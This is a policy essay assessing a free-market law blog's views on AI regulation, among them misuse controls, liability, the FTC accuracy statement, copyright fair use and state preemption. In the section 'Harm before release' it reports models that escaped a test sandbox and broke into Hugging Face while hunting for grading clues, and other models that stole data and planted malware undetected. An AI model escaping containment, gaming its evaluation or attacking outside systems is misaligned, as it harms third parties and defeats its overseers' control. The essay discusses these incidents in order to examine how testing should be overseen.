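Stout proposes access controls and penalties for misuse in place of verification. Companies could watch for unusual patterns in the use of their most sensitive capabilities. They might also check the identity of users who request those capabilities, as banks do with customers, an idea Stout calls "at least worth considering". Lawmakers would write clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and leave firms free to operate within those rules.

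This plan needs a company between the user and the model. An open-weight model has no such company, because once people download the parameters, nobody can see or refuse their requests. The blog's competition writers count on these models to keep competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google. If open-weight models trail the leaders in cybersecurity by six or seven months, as Barry estimated, a capability that companies restrict in spring may be free to download by winter. Someone would also have to define "sensitive capability", and Stout considers that kind of drafting too unsettled to support IVOs.

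For the rest, Stout relies on defence. The capabilities that help attackers also help defenders, so defensive AI should spread to every firm and eventually to individuals, like the personal security software in William Gibson's cyberpunk novels. Stout fears that a few licensed verifiers would slow this spread, but gives no estimate of the delay and no evidence that defenders would otherwise keep up. The argument is also about computers, whose software a company can patch within hours of an attack. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast. Biosecurity was half of what worried Ball, but Stout doesn't mention it after the post's opening.

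### From science fiction to "real risks"

The blog's tone on AI risk has changed more than its conclusions. In 2021 Pilkington was sceptical but fair-minded, and wrote that the idea of harm from TikTok's algorithm "is not fanciful". The most dismissive post appeared in 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. In it, Barczentewicz suspected activists and legislators of having "science-fiction scenarios" in mind. He asked whether the AI they imagined was "actually a null set", and wrote that their laws could only regulate "the equivalent of Excel spreadsheets at scale". In 2023 Stout and colleagues were still warning regulators against "thought experiments about speculative harms". They noted that some experts thought human-level general intelligence might be impossible, and cited a 1989 book by the physicist Roger Penrose for a sceptical view.

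By 2026 Stout was writing of "real risks". Stout jokes about teenage drivers and hammers rather than people who fear AI, but expresses alarm only about regulators and ends by warning that "oversight becomes the risk". This fits the distrust of dystopian thinking that Manne and Auer expressed in 2021.

On 1 December 2026, the "AI & Big Data" list in Truth on the Market's *The Archives* had no title about human extinction, loss of control over AI or a pause in its development. It also had none about SB 1047 or SB 53, two California bills at the centre of the American debate. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed obligations on developers of the most powerful models to avoid what the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* called "the more catastrophic possibilities". SB 53, now law, requires safety disclosures and incident reports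 from frontier developers and protects whistleblowers, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). The list also omits Stout's May post, so the blog may have covered some of these subjects under another heading.

If it has not, the gap matters for writers who reason from error costs. By the Hand formula, even a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss would justify spending up to $10 billion on precautions. The writers may think the probability is far lower or the precautions are useless, but the posts on AI safety rules never work through such a case.

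### Harm before release

Two months after Stout's post, a series of incidents tested its account of misuse. OpenAI had been evaluating models on cybersecurity challenges inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers and clues to how the testers would grade them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

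Anthropic then went through its own records. According to Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, a contractor had mistakenly put a test environment online months before, and the company's models had used the connection to get into three other firms' systems. The models had stolen data from one firm and planted malware at another, and nobody had noticed at the time.

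The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) stressed that no malicious person appeared to have started the Hugging Face attack and that nobody had directed it step by step. Stout's idea of misuse requires a person who misuses the tool, just as the camera requires a photographer. Barczentewicz had likewise written in 2022 that regulating AI really meant regulating "software-enabled extensions of human agency". But in July the people in charge had wanted a test result and had not intended a break-in.

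Stout's remedies are poorly suited to these events. Identity checks don't help when the developer itself is running the model. Monitoring for unusual behaviour could have helped, but Stout proposes it for customers' access, not for a company's own experiments. Defence had mixed results. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruders, but the break-ins by Anthropic's models went undetected for months.

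MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the law should cover experiments as well as products. They say that no developer can yet guarantee that a model will behave as intended or that a sandbox will contain a capable one. They also say that no company will slow down alone, because it fears that a rival would take a permanent lead. They therefore want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. They overstate when they say that none of the models involved was public, since one of those in the Hugging Face attack had already been released, according to Freedman and Hadfield. The harm still happened during a test, as their argument requires. They also regard the summer's talk of extinction as a distraction, so their case for regulating development does not depend on the scenarios that Barczentewicz called science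 fiction.

Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, use the same incidents to argue for IVOs. They write that the public knows about the failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's failures but not quite of OpenAI's, since Hugging Face had already reported the break-in. They also use two of Stout's examples, aviation and pharmaceuticals, to reach the opposite conclusion. They note that Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes may fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their trials.

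A yearly audit might well have missed a contractor's stray connection, though an auditor could have asked whether anyone was watching the tests. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents deals more directly with the failure to disclose them. The bill also covers the right stage, because its stated purpose is oversight of both "development and deployment" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

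It is unclear whether the blog has responded to any of this. Its listed posts from autumn 2026 include one on who should be held responsible for scam advertisements and one on Brazil's plans for competition law. Stout's question about where the risk attaches would still be a good place to start. In July it attached to the conditions of a test, in which OpenAI had left safeguards off, relied on a leaky sandbox and, according to MacCarthy and Beier, left the models unmonitored. A rule requiring developers to isolate and monitor their most dangerous experiments, and to report any escape, would address those conditions without regulating the school's spreadsheet. It would also be ex ante regulation, which the blog's writers usually oppose.

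## Existing law before new law: accuracy, speech, copyright and state rules

The blog's writers usually prefer applying general law to creating ex ante rules for AI. Fraud, discrimination and unsafe products are already illegal whatever technology a firm uses. In comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, ICLE called its version of this approach "strategic forbearance". Agencies would enforce existing statutes, watch what goes wrong, and write new rules only when they have evidence. Meanwhile, Congress would stop states from regulating how developers build models.

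Two of ICLE's examples show how general laws can apply to AI. The FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its software could do a lawyer's work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission got $365,000 from iTutorGroup, whose recruiting software automatically rejected older applicants. Neither agency needed a statute about AI. Both were easy cases, though, because false advertising and age limits in hiring are illegal with or without software.

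ICLE cites private spaceflight as a precedent for waiting to regulate AI. A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration for years from writing safety rules for commercial human spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to explain the risks to their passengers in writing and get their consent. But as ICLE notes, the agency still licensed launches and enforced safety standards for the general public. Congress therefore kept ex ante control over risks to people who had not agreed to them. A hospital that suffers an AI-driven cyberattack has not agreed to the risk either.

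### Chatbots that get facts wrong

Sperry (2023), in *How Will the Law Deal with AI Getting Facts Wrong?*, asked who would be liable when a chatbot spreads a falsehood. Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would probably not protect the developer, because it covers only information that someone else provides and a chatbot composes its own answers. A model that only chose which search results to highlight might still be protected.

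The most likely claim is defamation, because American law does not punish false statements in general. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, while a private person must prove only negligence. Sperry expected most plaintiffs to be public figures, since chatbots had little information about anyone else, and expected most of them to lose. He thought the best time to sue was while the products were new and often wrong, because a plaintiff could then plausibly call their release reckless.

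The result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) fits that forecast. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, finding that the company's warnings and the circumstances of the chat would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the claim as fact, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice. The negligence finding suggests that private people may lose too, which is worse for plaintiffs than Sperry expected.

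Few other American cases have got that far. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), technology companies settle most of these claims for fear that a loss would bring many more. Its contributor thought Wolf River, a private company suing Google, had a good chance because it needs to prove only negligence. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) predicted that courts would keep adapting ordinary defamation law to chatbots. Truth on the Market wants this too, but it depends on judges deciding cases, and settlements set no precedent for later plaintiffs to cite.

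A German court took a different view of warnings in June 2026. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". German law protects speakers less than the First Amendment does, so the ruling is a poor guide to American cases, but it shows that courts can hold a developer responsible for errors under general law, without a new AI statute.

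### The FTC's statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had ordered such a statement the previous December as part of a campaign against state AI laws. The policy statement rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

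Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory. AI companies have told the public, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what users ask, so users expect truthful answers. A company deceives them if it secretly trains its model to serve some other aim, such as correcting supposed "historical injustices" in the model's account of the facts. Hallucinations, the errors a model makes because of technical limits, are not deceptive unless the company misleads people about how common they are. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

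The FTC's main example of a harmful state law is Colorado's AI Act. It argues that a developer who fears liability for discriminatory outcomes might quietly alter accurate answers. In its press release, the FTC described such a law as "impliedly preempted", meaning displaced by federal law, to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had by then replaced the original Act with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

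The blog criticised the administration even though the administration was deregulatory and was attacking the kind of state law that ICLE dislikes. ICLE's *The FTC's AI Accuracy Statement Needs a Fact Check*, published in August 2026, agreed about the dangers of excessive regulation and a patchwork of state laws, but described the FTC's treatment of preemption as "more wish than doctrine" and added that "perhaps guiding enforcement was never quite the point."

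The post partly summarizes comments that ICLE had filed with the FTC. Under the agency's policy, deception requires a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. ICLE reviewed the terms of six AI providers and found that all warn of errors. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". ICLE considers Grok's description of itself as "truth-seeking" the sort of vague boast that courts ignore. It concludes that, on this record, reasonable consumers have little basis to expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality.

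The FTC's evidence about what consumers expect is thin. The consumer group NCLC (2026) traced it to a news article about a single study, in which 91% of one company's users did not fact-check the answers. People may skip checking because they are busy, so the figure is weak evidence of what they think the developer is trying to achieve.

But ICLE's survey of warnings does not address deliberate steering, which is part of the FTC's theory. A label warning that a bathroom scale may be off by a pound does not make the sale honest if the manufacturer has set the scale to read low. ICLE has a stronger argument when it complains that the FTC has identified few practices that would break the law.

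ICLE objects on constitutional grounds that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose training data and set policies for a model's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of social media feeds as protected speech, and lower courts have protected search rankings. The First Amendment also protects most false statements outside categories such as fraud and defamation. ICLE therefore argues that the FTC may police advertisements for a chatbot but not punish opinions in its answers. In a related argument, the digital rights group EFF (2026) noted that a language model is technically "accurate" when it matches the patterns in its training text, even if that text is wrong.

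ICLE is too confident that chatbot answers "readily" qualify as expression. It takes its test from Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, but Barrett also asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to a language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, early in the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. ICLE's view fits well with Sperry's. If higher courts accept it, the answers would be the company's own words, so the company could claim constitutional protection for them but would also be liable for any defamation in them.

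ICLE also expects competition to discourage slanted products. It points out that Google quickly revised a chatbot in 2024 after a public outcry over ideologically charged false outputs. Users could see those errors for themselves, but the FTC is worried about distortions they would not notice.

ICLE's argument on preemption is its strongest. ICLE notes that the FTC Act has always coexisted with state consumer law, so the Act does not occupy the whole field. Federal law can also displace a state law if a firm cannot obey both, but ICLE knows of no state AI law that creates such a conflict. A developer that adjusted its model to comply with Colorado's law could tell users about the change. The FTC might answer that Colorado's law still obstructs federal policy because, as Arnold & Porter suggest, such adjustments are hard to disclose fully. ICLE replies that Section 5's broad purpose is not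 enough to displace a state law.

Some AI companies would welcome a federal argument against state rules, so on this point ICLE did not simply take the side most convenient for its industry donors. Its speech argument, however, does suit those donors. R Street Institute, another free-market group, took a similar position in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), backing a national framework but opposing federal policing of what AI systems may express.

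### Copyright and the hope of a bargain

AI developers argue that training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. In March 2024 Stout doubted that this defence was as clear-cut as they believed. ICLE had already told the US Copyright Office that existing law may not support the defence.

Stout did not want copyright to block AI either. Stout preferred that rightsholders and developers bargain with each other, with Congress passing legislation to adjust existing law and help a market form.

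The EU lets developers mine text and data unless the owner opts out, and its AI Act requires them to respect those opt-outs and publish a summary of their training material. Stout thought these rules protected rightsholders better at first but could make the present standoff harder to resolve, while Congress could change American law in small steps. The post quotes the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, who observed that developers who disclosed their training data tended to be the ones sued. A duty to publish summaries may therefore encourage developers to reveal as little as the law allows.

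American judges began to rule in 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge rejected the fair use defence of a company that had copied a legal publisher's summaries to train a competing research tool, though the tool did not generate text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge held that training a chatbot on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had not proved harm to the market for their books, but the judge thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

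Stout was right that the fair-use defence was not clear-cut. But the developers won on training in both chatbot cases, so they have less reason to bargain. Anthropic's settlement compensated for pirating books, and under the *Bartz* ruling a developer can buy a book and train on it without a further licence.

Bargaining also costs money. If it cost $50 to find and sign up each of a million authors, a developer would spend $50 million before paying for a single work. Large publishers can negotiate their own licences, as Reddit did, but individual authors would probably need an organisation to license their works together.

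### Keeping states out of model design

The FTC claimed that federal law already displaces some state AI laws, but ICLE wants Congress to pass a new statute that does so explicitly. States could no longer regulate the design, development, training or validation of AI models. They could still enforce general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety, including tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Federal agencies could set performance standards in their own sectors.

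ICLE's case starts from the number of proposals. State legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, and R Street Institute put the number pending nationwide in July 2026 at more than 1,800, though most bills never become law. A strict state can also set the rule for everyone. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork partly because producers could choose not to sell there. ICLE argues that the developer of an open-weight model has no such choice, because anyone in New York can use the model once the developer publishes it.

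That is a real difference, but ICLE's evidence on costs is weaker. It cites an estimate from another field, that a patchwork of privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years. It also objects to a California law that makes developers publish documentation about their training data, arguing that nobody can train a separate model for each state. But a developer could comply with that law by publishing one document about one model. The objection is stronger against state laws that require conflicting changes to the model itself.

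ICLE takes its wording from the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". ICLE praises the phrase's breadth, but that breadth could undermine its own plan. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) and *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court used the Act to block states' general consumer protection laws, which ICLE wants states to keep. If a hospital sued a developer for testing a model carelessly, its claim would rest on general tort law but relate to validation, so a court following the airline cases might throw it out. Congress would have to protect such suits in the text.

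The law professor Zephyr Teachout shares ICLE's faith in existing law but draws the opposite conclusion about states. Her article *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) accuses AI companies of seeking exemption from ordinary law through preemption, a regulator of their own and antitrust immunity. She argues that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still act if companies capture the federal government. She credits liability with making cars safer and drug warnings better, and wants new safety laws as well.

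ICLE's plan would keep much of that enforcement if the tort exception held. But it would end the states' power to require precautions before an accident. Teachout's worry about capture applies most strongly there, because only a federal agency could then require them.

Others would preempt more state law than ICLE would. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas wants a federal moratorium partly because state liability rules would also fragment the market, according to an Institute for Law & AI blog post that argues against him. Frazier has found a tension in ICLE's position, since fifty states' tort laws can differ as much as fifty AI statutes. The post replies that liability is the best tool for addressing many of AI's harms.

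### When the harm is larger than the firm

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but objects to people who use liability "as if it were an argument *against* regulation". Marcus is criticizing the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, but the objection also applies to the blog's preference for ex post law. The DoNotPay and iTutorGroup cases show that Marcus goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation. Regulation can still make liability work better, for example by giving courts a standard for judging a developer's care.

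Another objection comes from within law and economics, and the economist Steven Shavell analysed it in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the harm exceeds the firm's assets. The Hand formula calls for any precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. But a firm with assets *A* that considers only its own losses will take a precaution only if *B* is less than *P* times the smaller of *L* and *A*.

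Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, so any precaution that removes the risk for less than that is worth buying. Here is what firms of different sizes would do:

| Firm's assets | Expected payment to victims | Buys a $40 million precaution? | Buys a $200 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | No | No |
| $10 billion | $100 million | Yes | No |
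| $100 billion | $500 million | Yes | Yes |

The smallest firm won't pay for even the $40 million precaution, although it would save the public more than twelve times its cost. Liability therefore deters a company like Google better than it deters a start-up, and the blog's competition writers are counting on start-ups to challenge Google. The same limit weakens Teachout's argument that investors will refuse to fund dangerous products, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

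Governments can narrow the gap by requiring firms to buy insurance, which gives an insurer with more money a reason to demand precautions. American law already does this for private space launches, the industry ICLE holds up as a model of forbearance. But insurers may not want to cover the largest AI risks, and compulsory insurance is itself an ex ante rule.

ICLE comes closest to an answer in its White House comments, where it supports performance standards from expert agencies. Such standards could work for aircraft or medical devices, but a general-purpose model that helps someone attack a power grid or design a virus does not belong to any one sector. ICLE also argues that waiting has "option value" because regulators can write a better rule once they know more. That argument holds when regulators can correct a mistake later, but they could not undo an epidemic with a later rule.
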